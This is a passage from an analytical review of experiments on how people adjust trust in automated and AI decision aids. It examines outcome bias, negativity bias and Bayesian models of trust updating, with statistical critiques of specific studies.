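Yang and colleagues expected a good outcome to increase the credit that people give to correct advice, but it made no significant difference. They suggest this was due to the self-serving bias, people's tendency to protect their self-esteem by crediting themselves for successes and blaming outside causes for failures. In pattern 011, the participant was wrong at first and succeeded largely because of the aid. Admitting this would be uncomfortable, so participants may have given the aid less credit than it deserved, which would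 have hidden the effect of the good outcome.

This is possible, but Yang and colleagues proposed it after seeing the result, and they did not ask participants whom they credited or blamed. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table, because pattern 011 produced the largest increase in trust of any pattern, even though crediting the aid should have been uncomfortable in that situation. For the explanation to hold, the increase would otherwise have been even larger.

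The self-serving bias could also have the opposite effect. Someone who ignored good advice and ended up wrong (pattern 010) could protect their self-esteem by dismissing the aid's right answer as a fluke. Their trust would then rise less, widening the gap between the two patterns. Because the bias could explain either a gap or no gap, it is hard to test with these data.

The self-serving bias could also account for the result that Yang and colleagues attribute to outcome bias. In pattern 100, participants had the right answer but abandoned it because of the aid's advice. If they blamed the aid to protect their self-esteem, their trust would fall further than in pattern 101, where they had no failure to explain. Accepting the self-serving bias as the reason for the null result therefore makes the positive result harder to interpret.

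Experiments on how people divide credit and blame between themselves and machines give the explanation only limited support. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar tested for the bias by sending 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app described as an intelligent teammate. Regardless of how the students performed, the researchers told some they had come first out of 74 players and others they had come 68th. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much control they felt they had (p = .06) or in how deliberate they thought the app's actions were (p = .15).

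Less sociable students felt more in control after winning, as the self-serving bias predicts. But they also saw less intention in the app after losing, when the bias should have led them to blame it. The sample was very small, and asking whether an app "deliberately acted in the given way" is a poor measure of blame.

Much larger studies also provide evidence against a general tendency to blame the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants judged who was responsible when a team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear who was at fault. They held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. In the last study, some participants imagined themselves in the team and others imagined someone else. People assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned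 to others, but they still took on more when their partner was an AI system. However, these findings concern blame for mistakes, while Yang and colleagues' explanation requires people to withhold credit for a success.

A simpler explanation is that the outcome has only a small effect on trust after correct advice. Successes changed trust by less than two points in every pattern, so one success could not affect trust much more than another.

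### Earlier and later evidence from the same group

Yang and colleagues describe their 2021 experiment as the first, to their knowledge, on how outcome bias and the contrast effect influence moment-to-moment trust, but Yang had reported similar patterns five years earlier. In *How users adjust trust in automation*, Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016) found that good advice raised trust less when users were more capable of doing the task themselves, and that users partly forgave bad advice if their final performance did not suffer. They already noted that users were not judging the aid strictly by the quality of its advice. The 2021 paper connects these patterns to the literature on outcome bias and contrast effects, so its hypotheses drew on the earlier findings as well as that literature. Those findings also make it less likely that the 2021 results were a fluke, although Yang worked on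 both studies.

Rice, Trafimow and colleagues had also found a contrast effect on trust. In *Impact of the Contrast Effect on Trust Ratings and Behavior with Automated Systems*, they showed people positive or negative images and found that these changed how much people then trusted others. Their experiment used unrelated images, whereas the 2021 experiment contrasted the aid's answer with the user's own.

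Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported outcome bias again in a later experiment, described in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*. They gave 35 students 60 trials in which they had to find a rotated version of a three-dimensional shape among five pictures. An aid then named the shape it recognised in the picture the student had chosen, and the student decided whether their choice had been right. If the student had chosen the wrong picture, the aid could mistake it for either a third shape or the correct one. The second error would falsely indicate that the student's answer was right.

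Trust fell by an average of 7.0 points after false reassurance and 0.8 points after the other kind of error. Students reached the right final decision in 24% of cases after false reassurance, compared with 63% after the other kind of error. Kim and colleagues conclude that students penalised the aid more when its error led to a worse result.

False reassurance is worse advice than reporting a third shape, however, because it points to the wrong decision. An aid that reports a third shape has misidentified the picture, but it still correctly indicates that the picture doesn't match, so a student who acts on it will reject the wrong answer. A sensible user would therefore penalise false reassurance more even if both trials ended the same way, so the experiment provides little independent support for outcome bias. Testing for the bias would require comparing good and bad outcomes after the same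 kind of error.

### Stated limitations, and the missing test of hindsight

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a single question may not capture every aspect of trust, and suggest developing a short scale of several questions that people could answer repeatedly. They also propose experiments that deliberately produce the two patterns they had to exclude. Because picture recognition is fairly simple, they want the outcome effect examined in more demanding work such as medical decision-making.

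The 2021 experiment did not test hindsight bias. The researchers describe the usual test, in which people estimate how likely several outcomes are, learn which one occurred, and then estimate the likelihoods again, but they chose to focus on outcome bias and the contrast effect as particularly relevant to trust. Their data also could not show whether hindsight bias occurred. Participants rated their confidence in their own first answers, but they never estimated how likely the aid was to be right on a given trial, before or after they learned the result.

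## Why failures move trust more than successes

An aid's failures lower trust more than its successes raise it, a finding usually called negativity bias. The common explanations come from research on how people respond to good and bad events in general. One is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum of money more than one enjoys gaining the same sum. People may likewise feel an aid's errors more than its help. Another is that bad events attract more attention than good ones and stay in memory longer.

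Even a careful learner would react more to an aid's failures than to its successes, because an aid worth using succeeds much more often than it fails, which makes its failures more surprising. Under both explanations above, however, the larger reaction to failure is a distortion.

### One failure and twenty successes

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair, and the students could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it. Two groups of 22 worked for four half-hour blocks, in which they received 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. One group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The students rated their trust on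 a ten-point scale before each block and at the end.

In the group without the early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped to slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis. In the other group, trust was still reduced five correct diagnoses after the early failure, and it recovered slowly after that. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

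They explain these results with two feedback loops. Good advice gradually builds trust, so people check the aid less, and if nothing goes wrong they check it less still. Failures have the opposite effect, through a second and much stronger loop. Students who had experienced the early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the other group, and they kept checking at this rate even as their trust recovered. Counting two further groups who worked for only one block, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 without one.

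### Thirty pharmacists and two kinds of error

The students saw only one or two failures. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested a pill-recognition system that failed more often. Thirty pharmacists each checked 100 bottles with the system, which recommended accepting or rejecting each one. It was right about 82 bottles, approving 60 that were correctly filled and rejecting 22 that were wrongly filled. It also rejected 16 correctly filled bottles (false alarms) and approved 2 wrongly filled ones (misses). As in the 2026 pharmacy study, which used a similar task, the pharmacists received feedback and rated their trust after every trial.

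Trust changed significantly more after the system's errors than after its correct recommendations (z = −11.30, p < .001), which Kim and colleagues call a pronounced negativity bias.

Misses also lowered trust more than false alarms did (d = 0.48). One pharmacist commented, "I didn't lose as much trust when AI rejected the correct drug." A miss could send a patient home with the wrong drug, which is worse than the second look a false alarm requires. If trust concerns whether the aid will help people reach their goals, as in Lee and See's definition, a more harmful error should reduce it more.

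The evidence on misses is limited, however. Each pharmacist saw only two misses, on the same two bottles and at the same points in the session, because everyone saw the bottles in the same order. Anything unusual about those bottles or their timing would look like an effect of misses in general.

Half of the pharmacists also saw how certain the system was. For each picture, its neural network made 50 slightly different predictions, and a histogram showed the probability that each one gave to the pill the system had named. The difference between misses and false alarms was significant only in this group (d = 0.76, compared with 0.01 in the group without the histogram). Misses lowered trust more when pharmacists could see the histogram, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this was because it had shown high certainty when the system was wrong.

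When the system correctly rejected a wrongly filled bottle, trust rose among pharmacists without the histogram but fell among those with it. In 16 of these 22 trials, the histogram was widely spread, indicating that the system was unsure. Trust therefore depended on both whether the system was right and how certain it appeared.

By the end, pharmacists with the histogram trusted the system more (p = .04). But that p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .07. Their average trust over the whole session was not significantly higher.

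### The arithmetic of steady trust

Finding that falls are larger than rises is not enough to show a bias. Suppose an aid is right on a share *r* of trials and a person's trust is roughly steady over a long session. The rises and falls must then cancel out:

r × average rise = (1 − r) × average fall

The average fall divided by the average rise is therefore r/(1 − r). An aid that is 80% reliable succeeds four times for every failure, so each failure has to lower trust four times as much as each success raises it. If successes and failures both moved trust by four points, 100 trials with this aid would raise it by 240 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

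For the pharmacists' 82% system, the expected ratio is about 4.6. In the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, the aids were right 80% of the time on average, so steady trust would imply a ratio of about 4. Yang and colleagues did not compare the observed ratio with this figure, but their published averages allow a rough comparison. The observed ratio was 2.6 when participants were wrong both before and after the advice (4.2 points to 1.6), and 3.1 when they were right both times (3.7 to 1.2).

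Both ratios are below 4, so the falls were too small, relative to the rises, to keep trust steady. In the 2026 pharmacy study, Kim and colleagues found a ratio of 5.3 (15.8 points to 3.0), above the 3.8 expected at 79% reliability. However, their averages include the size of every change in trust, whether up or down, so the formula does not strictly apply.

Yang and colleagues emphasise that failures still had the larger effect when the aid made 12 errors in 40 trials, many more than in earlier experiments. By this arithmetic, failures should have the larger effect for any aid that is right more than half the time, as long as trust stays roughly level.

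### What an unbiased learner would do

The arithmetic shows that the falls have to be larger, but not that people are learning sensibly. For that, we need a model of a sensible learner. The usual choice for an aid that is simply right or wrong is a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. It has two ingredients here: the person's current estimate of the aid's reliability, *m*, and the weight of the evidence behind it, *n*, measured in trials. With each new trial, Bayes' rule changes the estimate as follows:

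Rise after a success = (1 − m) / (n + 1)

Fall after a failure = m / (n + 1)

The fall after a failure divided by the rise after a success is m/(1 − m), where m is the learner's current estimate of the aid's reliability. Once that estimate matches the true reliability, r, this is the same ratio as before, r/(1 − r). Failures change her estimate more than successes do because she expects success, so a failure is further from what she expected. This happens even though she has no aversion to losses and does not dwell on bad events.

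Suppose someone thinks an aid is right 75% of the time, based on the equivalent of 17 trials of evidence. She would raise her estimate by 1.4 percentage points after a success and lower it by 4.2 after a failure. These changes are close to the averages in the 2021 experiment.

The same model gives a benchmark for the 20 correct diagnoses in Manzey and colleagues' study. The number of successes needed to cancel out one failure is also m/(1 − m), where m is the estimate before the failure, regardless of how much evidence that estimate rests on. Someone who believed that the aid was right 95% of the time would need 19 successes to return to that belief. Slow recovery from one failure is therefore consistent with unbiased learning if the students had very high expectations, though their trust ratings alone can't establish that they did. The model also predicts that a second failure will lower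 the estimate less than the first did if it follows a run of successes, because the estimate then rests on more evidence.

### Does the ratio change with reliability?

A good argument for negativity bias over this kind of learning comes from the 2021 experiment, which included aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. If people were learning in this way, falls in trust should have been about 2.3, 4 and 9 times as large as rises at those respective levels. But reliability had no significant effect on trust adjustments.

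The table compares the predictions for a Bayesian learner whose estimate matches the aid's reliability and is based on 17 trials' worth of evidence. The last column gives participants' average trust at the end of the 2021 experiment.

| Aid's reliability | Fall ÷ rise | Predicted rise | Predicted fall | Actual trust after trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 56.6 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 73.8 |
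| 90% | 9.0 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 81.6 |

Although the ratios differ greatly, the predicted falls differ by only about one point. Each group had about 25 people, and their individual falls had standard deviations of more than four points, so the experiment would probably have missed a difference this small.

The rises in trust are a better test because they varied much less from person to person, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.7. The predicted difference between the 70% and 90% groups is again about one point, which would be a large effect here, and the experiment was designed to detect large effects. The lack of a significant difference is therefore evidence against the simple Bayesian account, at least for successes.

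However, the final trust ratings suggest that the adjustments differed between the groups. Replacing a success with a failure lowered trust by roughly five to six points on average. The 70% group saw eight more errors than the 90% group, so if adjustments had been the same size in both, its final trust would have been about 40 to 46 points lower. It was only 25 points lower. Unless the 70% group started with much more trust, some of the adjustments must have depended on reliability. This calculation is rough because it applies averages for particular performance patterns to whole sessions, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the non-significant result.

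An experiment with a mostly unreliable aid would test more clearly whether failures move trust more because they are surprising or because they are bad. Suppose an aid is right only 30% of the time and people know it, so that successes are the surprising events. If only surprise matters, a success should move trust about 2.3 times as much as a failure. If bad events also weigh more because they are bad, the ratio should be lower.

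### Separate weights for successes and failures

Guo and Yang allow for a real bias by giving successes and failures separate weights in their tally of good and bad experiences. With equal weights, their model is the Beta learner just described, and failures move trust more than successes whenever trust is above 0.5. Giving failures more weight lowers this threshold. For example, if failures have a weight of 50, successes have a weight of 20, and the running totals of good and bad experiences add up to 100, failures move trust more whenever trust is above one third.

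When Guo and Yang fitted the model to their 39 participants, the weight for failures was generally larger. They take this to mean that most failures changed trust more than successes did. But with a reliable aid, failures would change trust more even if the weights were equal. Unequal weights would mean that people counted each failure as more than one failure, which departs from Bayesian learning if the aid's reliability is constant.

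Once trust has settled, comparing the average fall with the average rise can't reveal whether someone gives failures more weight than successes. Suppose two people use an aid that is right 80% of the time. One gives successes and failures equal weight, and her trust settles at 0.80. The other gives failures a weight of 50 and successes a weight of 20, and his trust settles at about 0.62. For both of them, the average fall is four times as large as the average rise. His lower trust offsets his heavier weight on failures because it leaves less room to fall and more room to rise. The bias affects the level at which trust settles, so an experimenter looking for it has to compare that level with the aid's reliability.

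By this standard, the 2021 results are weak evidence of negativity bias, since all three groups ended with trust below their aid's reliability. If the ratings had stopped changing and each point on the scale meant one percentage point of reliability, Guo and Yang's formula would imply that failures counted 1.4 to 2 times as much as successes.

But points on a trust scale are not percentages of reliability. If a participant knew that an aid was right 80% of the time but rated her trust at 60, the fitted model would give her failures 2.7 times as much weight as successes. The same problem affects the drone data. Participants in that experiment also reported after every trial how reliable they thought the drones were. Those reports would allow a cleaner test, but Guo and Yang modelled only trust.

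### Are people less forgiving of machines?

People might give an aid's errors extra weight because they expect machines to be perfect. This is one proposed explanation for algorithm aversion, the finding that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake sometimes use its advice less than a human's, even when the algorithm performs better.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) looked for this reaction among 87 people who forecast river levels over ten rounds. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. Some believed the adviser was an algorithm and others believed it was a human expert, but both groups received the same advice, which was very poor in the first round and good in the other nine. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring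 it and 1 means adopting it completely.

Participants showed no algorithm aversion immediately after the bad advice. From the first round to the second, the change in the use of advice differed by only 0.007 between the algorithm and expert groups. From the second round to the tenth, use of the algorithm's advice grew by 0.28 more than use of the expert's (p < .10), or by 0.32 more after adjusting for initial expectations (p < .05).

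The early result is weak evidence that people are equally forgiving of both kinds of adviser. Its standard error was 0.137, so the data are compatible with a difference of more than 0.25 in either direction, on a measure that averaged only 0.36. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed a difference. Participants did not start with noticeably higher expectations of the algorithm, so the proposed cause of aversion may have been missing. They could also see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so a sensible person would not react strongly to one bad forecast. The experiment compares two kinds of adviser, so it can't establish whether failures have too much influence in general.

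### Asking people how accurate they think the aid is

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked people to estimate an AI's accuracy, which avoided the ambiguity of trust ratings. Their 240 online participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, with ten trials of each. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel-planning trials and 90% of the trials with questions about pictures. After every trial, participants learned whether it had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right on the next.

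Before each task, the researchers also asked participants what they would believe if the assistant's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. They used the responses to infer how much weight each person gave to prior evidence, the *n* in the Beta model. They could then calculate how far each person's estimate should move on each trial, given that person's starting point.

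On average, estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect updating). Biswas and colleagues call this underreaction to evidence "conservatism". It counts against the idea that people generally overreact to what they see an aid do. But the slope combines successes and failures, so people could still have underreacted less to failures than to successes.

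*The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that participants left their estimate unchanged on 67.3% of trials. They were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they had expected, as the Beta model would suggest. The paper also provides some evidence that, when the surprise was equally large, participants were somewhat less likely to change their estimate after a correct answer than after an error (odds ratio 0.88).

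This is closer to a real test of negativity bias than comparing average falls and rises, because it accounts for what people expected. The effect is small, though, and the reanalysis lists other possible explanations, such as people using the scale coarsely or having little room to raise an already high estimate.

In the same reanalysis, the most common best-fitting model among participants who did update was one with different responses to good and bad news. But this model is hard to identify with only ten trials per task. When the researchers simulated data from it, their method correctly identified it only 40% of the time.

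*Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that errors can affect trust more or less than correct answers do, depending on whether the AI is overconfident or underconfident. Participants worked with an AI that stated its confidence in each answer, and the researchers estimated their learning rates, or how strongly they responded to the gap between what they expected and what happened. When the AI was overconfident, errors had the larger effect on participants' general trust in it. When it was underconfident, correct answers had the larger effect, with a learning rate of 0.51 compared with 0.14 after errors. When the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, the rates were closer to equal.

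The researchers think this happens because people learn most from whichever outcome reveals more about the AI. That is an error when the AI has claimed to be sure, and a correct answer when it has claimed to be unsure. A fixed tendency to give bad events more weight would not produce this reversal. The same reasoning could explain why the pharmacists lost more trust after a miss when the histogram had shown high certainty.

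## Outcome bias: judging the aid by how the task ended

Judging a decision by its outcome is an error, called outcome bias, when the judge already knew everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey built this condition into their stories. Readers of the bypass case knew as much as the physician did, including the 8% risk of death, so the patient's death gave them no new information about the quality of the decision.

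The decision to operate can be judged by the stated odds, which are the same whether the patient lives or dies. Without the operation, the 55-year-old can expect 10 more years. With it, he has a 92% chance of 15 more, an average of 13.8 years, if the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation. He would also be in less pain.

A later survey uses the same story for a stricter test. In one question, *Block: Outcome bias – success*, the risk is still 8% and the operation succeeds. In the other, *Block: Outcome bias – failure*, the risk is only 2% and the life expectancy is raised to 75, but the patient dies. By the same arithmetic, the second operation offers an average of 19.6 more years, so that physician made the better decision. Someone who rates him lower can't claim to have used the outcome only to choose between two equally good decisions.

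When asked, Baron and Hershey's participants said they should not consider outcomes when judging a decision, yet outcomes affected their ratings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, the 2023 replication, the effects were larger than in the original (d between 0.77 and 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53). The outcome also changed how responsible people held the decision-maker and the extent to which they thought others would have made the same choice.

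*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a failed attempt to reproduce a related finding, that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems to observers. Trust in an aid is a different judgement, so researchers have to test separately whether outcomes affect it.

### When an outcome is evidence

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the subject with the subtitle "When is it justified?" For an automated aid, the answer depends on what the user can find out. An outcome adds nothing if, once the user knows whether the aid was right, that outcome is equally likely with a good aid and a poor one:

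P(outcome | aid right or wrong, good aid) = P(outcome | aid right or wrong, poor aid)

The likelihood ratio for the outcome is then 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the user's opinion of the aid where it was.

The equation fails in two common situations. In the first, the user never learns whether the aid was right. The nurse hears whether patients came back but not whether the aid's recommendation was correct, so a bad outcome is some evidence that the aid erred. In the second, the aid's errors vary in size. A navigation aid can underestimate a journey by five minutes or by an hour, and a driver who misses a flight has probably experienced one of the larger errors, which a poor aid makes more often.

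Neither situation applies to the 2021 picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the aid was either right or wrong and participants could work out which. When the aid had been wrong and the participant's first answer right, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. The final answer added no information about the aid's accuracy, so if trust is an opinion about accuracy, the extra 1.3-point drop looks like a bias.

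### Outcome, or being misled?

In that comparison, the aid had misled the participant on every trial that ended badly, so participants might have been reacting to the bad outcome or to being misled.

Participants also chose when to follow the aid. They presumably followed it more often when they trusted it or felt unsure of their own answer, and either could affect how far their trust fell afterwards.

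Prior trust alone probably can't explain the gap. In the Beta model, a learner with 17 trials' worth of evidence would show a 1.3-point gap only if their trust had been about 23 points higher before the errors they followed than before the errors they rejected. That is a large average difference within the same people.

The timing of the errors is a more plausible explanation. A learner who thinks the aid is right 75% of the time lowers her estimate by 5.0 points after an error if she has 14 trials' worth of evidence, and by about 3.8 if she has 19. Yang and colleagues observed almost exactly these two falls. If participants followed the aid more readily at first and became warier as they saw it fail, the errors they followed would tend to come earlier than the ones they didn't follow, and earlier errors lower trust more. An average difference of five trials would be enough to produce the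 whole effect without any bias. Whether there was such a difference is unknown, but comparing errors at similar points in the session would settle the question.

Low confidence could make people judge an aid's error more harshly or less harshly. Someone who is unsure needs the aid more and may resent its error more. But people are usually unsure because the pictures are hard to tell apart, and an error on a hard pair is weaker evidence against an aid than an error on an easy one. The participants' confidence ratings would make it possible to compare trials on which they felt equally sure.

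Researchers could remove the effect of these choices by making the aid's advice binding on some randomly chosen trials. Participants' trust in the aid or themselves would then not affect whether they ended up wrong on those trials. This would still not separate a bad ending from harm done by the aid, because the aid would have caused every bad ending on those trials.

### The reply from expected help

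That last problem may not be a problem if trust concerns expected help, as it does in Lee and See's definition. An aid's error does harm when it leads someone to abandon a right answer, but not when the user ignores it. On this view, people who trust the aid less after being misled are responding to whether it helped them, which is what the trust question is about.

The reply can be made more precise. In a task with two answers, advice helps only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and harms only when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The aid's value to the user is then:

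Value per trial = share of trials where it rescues an answer − share of trials where it spoils one

Most of the change in trust followed the aid's accuracy, whether or not its advice affected the result. Trust fell by 3.7 points after an error that participants rejected, about three quarters of the fall after an error that misled them. It rose by 1.2 points after advice that only confirmed a right answer. Neither change would be expected if participants had judged the aid only by its effect on the result. Good advice that participants took, correcting their answer, raised trust only slightly more than good advice they ignored (1.9 points compared with 1.6).

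A user who looks ahead should trust the aid less even after an error she catches, because she may miss later ones. An error that fools her is also evidence that she is worse at catching errors than she thought. Suppose it lowers the number she expects to catch from 60 in every 100 to 55. She should now expect to miss 45 in 100 instead of 40, even though her estimate of the aid's accuracy is the same as if she had caught the error. It would then be reasonable for her trust to fall somewhat more than after an error she caught, but we can't tell whether 1.3 points is too much without knowing what she believed beforehand.

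This defence depends on how participants understood the question. They rated their "trust" on a line that didn't mention accuracy or usefulness, so some may have rated accuracy and others usefulness. A study could separate the two by asking participants how often the aid is right and how much they expect it to help them. Being misled may reasonably change how much help they expect. If it also changed their estimate of how often the aid is right by more than the error itself justified, the defence would fail. Biswas and colleagues have already shown that people can give such estimates after every trial.

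### False reassurance

Later experimenters have also reported outcome effects, but in each case it matters whether the outcome varied while the aid's accuracy stayed the same. In Kim and colleagues' 2023 mental-rotation experiment, trust fell by 7.0 points after false reassurance and by 0.8 points when the aid reported a third shape.

Kim and colleagues give the difference as 8.98 points in their text, but the averages in their table are only 6.2 points apart. The smaller figure is probably correct, because the table's averages and standard deviations produce a test statistic (F) of about 8.5, close to the reported 8.57, whereas a difference of 8.98 would produce about 18. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the test also seems to have treated the two sets of averages as coming from different people, although they came from the same 35 students, four of whom never received false reassurance.

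Kim and colleagues attribute the larger fall in trust after false reassurance to the worse outcome, but their own figures make this unlikely to be the main reason. Students made the wrong final decision 38.5 percentage points more often after false reassurance than after the other error. If the two errors were otherwise equivalent, each bad ending would have to lower trust by an extra 16 points to produce the gap of 6.2. In the 2021 experiment, the extra fall after a bad ending was 1.3 points, which would produce a gap of only half a point here.

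Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, most obviously that false reassurance is worse advice. Consistent with this, the students took 3.3 seconds to make their final decision after false reassurance and 4.8 seconds after the other error, as one would expect if the aid had removed their doubts.

The fall of 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0 across 35 students, is statistically indistinguishable from no change. In the picture-recognition task, errors that did no harm were still followed by a fall of 3.7 points. The difference makes sense if people judge advice partly by what it tells them to do, since reporting a third shape still correctly implied that the student had picked the wrong picture.

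The same experiment allowed a better test. Students caught about a quarter of the false reassurances, so comparing these with the ones they accepted would have held the type of error constant. There would have been little data, because the aid named the target shape on only 10% of the 60 trials, which allows at most six false reassurances per student. The comparison would also have reintroduced the confound between outcome and whether students followed the aid.

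A later paper, *Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kim, Lester and Yang, 2025), examines the same types of error more fully. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the paper, lists the same trial steps as the 2023 experiment. The data may well be the same too, in which case this is not a second test. According to the summary, false reassurance again produced the largest fall in trust and the worst decisions, while students performed about as well after the harmless error as after correct advice.

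In one place the summary reports a small rise in trust after the harmless error, and in another a moderate fall. If students did equally well after both kinds of advice but lost trust only after the error, they were penalising the aid for a mistake that did no damage. If their trust rose, they were giving it credit for a mistake that happened to be useful. In either case, comparing false reassurance with the harmless error varies both the advice and the outcome.

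### A robot that leaves the planned route

An experimenter can decide the outcome in advance so that participants' own choices don't determine it. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, did this in a simulated military mission with 82 people, mostly students. Each participant followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter was due to drop supplies. On a training run, the robot kept to the planned route and crossed a river by a bridge. On the next run, it turned off the route and headed for the riverbed.

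For half the participants, the robot explained that the river had dried up and that it had detected a faster route. For the others, it turned without saying anything. At the riverbed, participants read on the screen that the team had either arrived two minutes early and succeeded or arrived too late and failed. The researchers assigned the endings at random, and everyone had to stay close to the robot, so nobody's ending depended on whether they had chosen to trust it.

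Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on an 11-statement questionnaire, answering each statement on a scale from 1 to 7. Just before the message, the groups with good and bad endings did not differ significantly. Just after it, their ratings were 1.6 points apart (p < .001), or about 27% of the scale's length. The corresponding gap in the picture-recognition experiment was 1.3%.

However, participants also learned from the messages whether the robot had judged the riverbed correctly. Those with the good outcome read that the riverbed "had indeed dried up", while those with the bad outcome read that it had not dried up fully and that quicksand made it impossible to cross. The robot's accuracy therefore changed together with the outcome. In the groups that had heard an explanation, the bad ending also showed that the explanation was false.

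Sensible learners could differ by this much. In the Beta model, if two people start with the same estimate and one sees a success while the other sees a failure, their estimates end up 1/(n + 1) apart, whatever the starting estimate. A gap of 27% means that their prior opinion carried the weight of a little under three trials (n). These participants had watched the robot complete one training run, so it would be reasonable for their prior opinion to carry so little weight. This is only a rough check, because the questionnaire did not ask for an estimate of reliability.

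In the questionnaire, the ending affected ratings of the robot's ability more than ratings of its integrity, which is also consistent with people having learned about its competence. Ratings of its benevolence are harder to interpret because the groups already differed on them at the start of the second run, before the robot had left the route.

Kox and colleagues had expected the bad ending to reduce trust more when the robot had turned without explaining why. They based this partly on outcome bias and on the 2021 experiment. The explanation did protect trust at the moment of the turn, when a 1.2-point gap opened between people who received it and people who didn't. But the ending had about the same effect with or without the explanation (p = .445 for the difference). With about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

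A small change to the story would have made it a real test of outcome bias. The robot could be wrong about the riverbed in both versions, making the team late each time. If the helicopter were on time in one version and delayed in the other, the team would miss the supplies only in the first. The robot's judgement would then be equally poor in both versions, and only the outcome would differ.

### How serious an error could have been

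Other researchers have kept the number of errors constant and varied how serious they were. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 online participants to imagine that they were military operators looking for security risks, or moderators protecting children from harmful pictures on social media. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. In a quarter of the conditions, the system made no mistakes. In the rest, it made one serious or mild mistake, a false alarm about something harmless, which came first, last or somewhere in between.

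At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the serious conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones (p = .039). Freel and colleagues call the effect of severity small to moderate. They report a partial eta squared of 0.04, which means that severity accounted for about 4% of the variation not due to the other factors. The value calculated from their F statistic is closer to 0.01, which is small. The averages also include people who saw no mistake, so they probably understate the difference among those who did.

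The difference in trust between serious and mild mistakes was larger when the mistake came on the last image, with average trust at 2.72 after a serious mistake and 3.35 after a mild one. This happened mainly in the military scenario, where trust was 0.91 points lower after a serious last mistake than after a mild one. None of the comparisons in the social media scenario was significant. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

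Accuracy did stay fixed here, at 13 right out of 14, but the experiment had no outcomes to vary, since nobody acted on the false alarms and no harm followed. The experiment varied how much harm such a mistake could do, which a careful person should consider before relying on a system. A surgeon who cuts an artery is worse than one who nicks the skin, even if both make the same number of errors. If two surgeons made the same slip and one patient happened to die, outcome bias would mean thinking worse of that patient's surgeon.

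The serious and mild mistakes also involved different images. Freel and colleagues chose the images by having 117 other people judge 30 candidates. This showed that the mistakes differed in perceived severity, but not that they were equally easy to make. If the serious mistakes were also more obvious to people, they would be better evidence that the system was poor. An experimenter could avoid this problem by using one misclassified image and changing only the description of what the system's alarm would trigger.

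*Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025) uses eye tracking to study the same question in an AI-assisted task with 35 participants. Eye movements can show whether people check an aid more closely when its errors would have worse consequences. Closer checking would be sensible even for someone whose opinion of the aid's accuracy had not changed.

### The same bad ending with right and wrong advice

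If people judged advisers mainly by outcomes, they should judge them about equally after equally bad outcomes. Stachowicz and Idzikowska provide such a comparison in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*. They asked 212 people in Poland to imagine themselves in three stories, about buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. In each, an algorithm or a human expert gave advice and the story ended badly. Half the participants read that they had followed wrong advice, and the rest read that they had rejected correct advice.

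In the ticket story, for example, the adviser recommends waiting. Those who wait see the price rise, and those who buy at once see it fall, so both groups overpay. Yet willingness to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 1.95 among those who had followed wrong advice and 3.75 among those who had rejected right advice. Participants evidently did not blame the adviser for a bad outcome when its advice had been right.

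As Stachowicz and Idzikowska point out, accuracy is completely confounded with following the advice, so part of the gap may be resentment at having been misled. People reported about equally high regret in both situations (p = .707), which suggests that greater regret alone doesn't explain why they rejected the adviser. But the regret scores were unreliable, because answers to the two statements used to measure regret were often inconsistent. People who imagine overpaying for a ticket may also react differently from people who have actually lost money.

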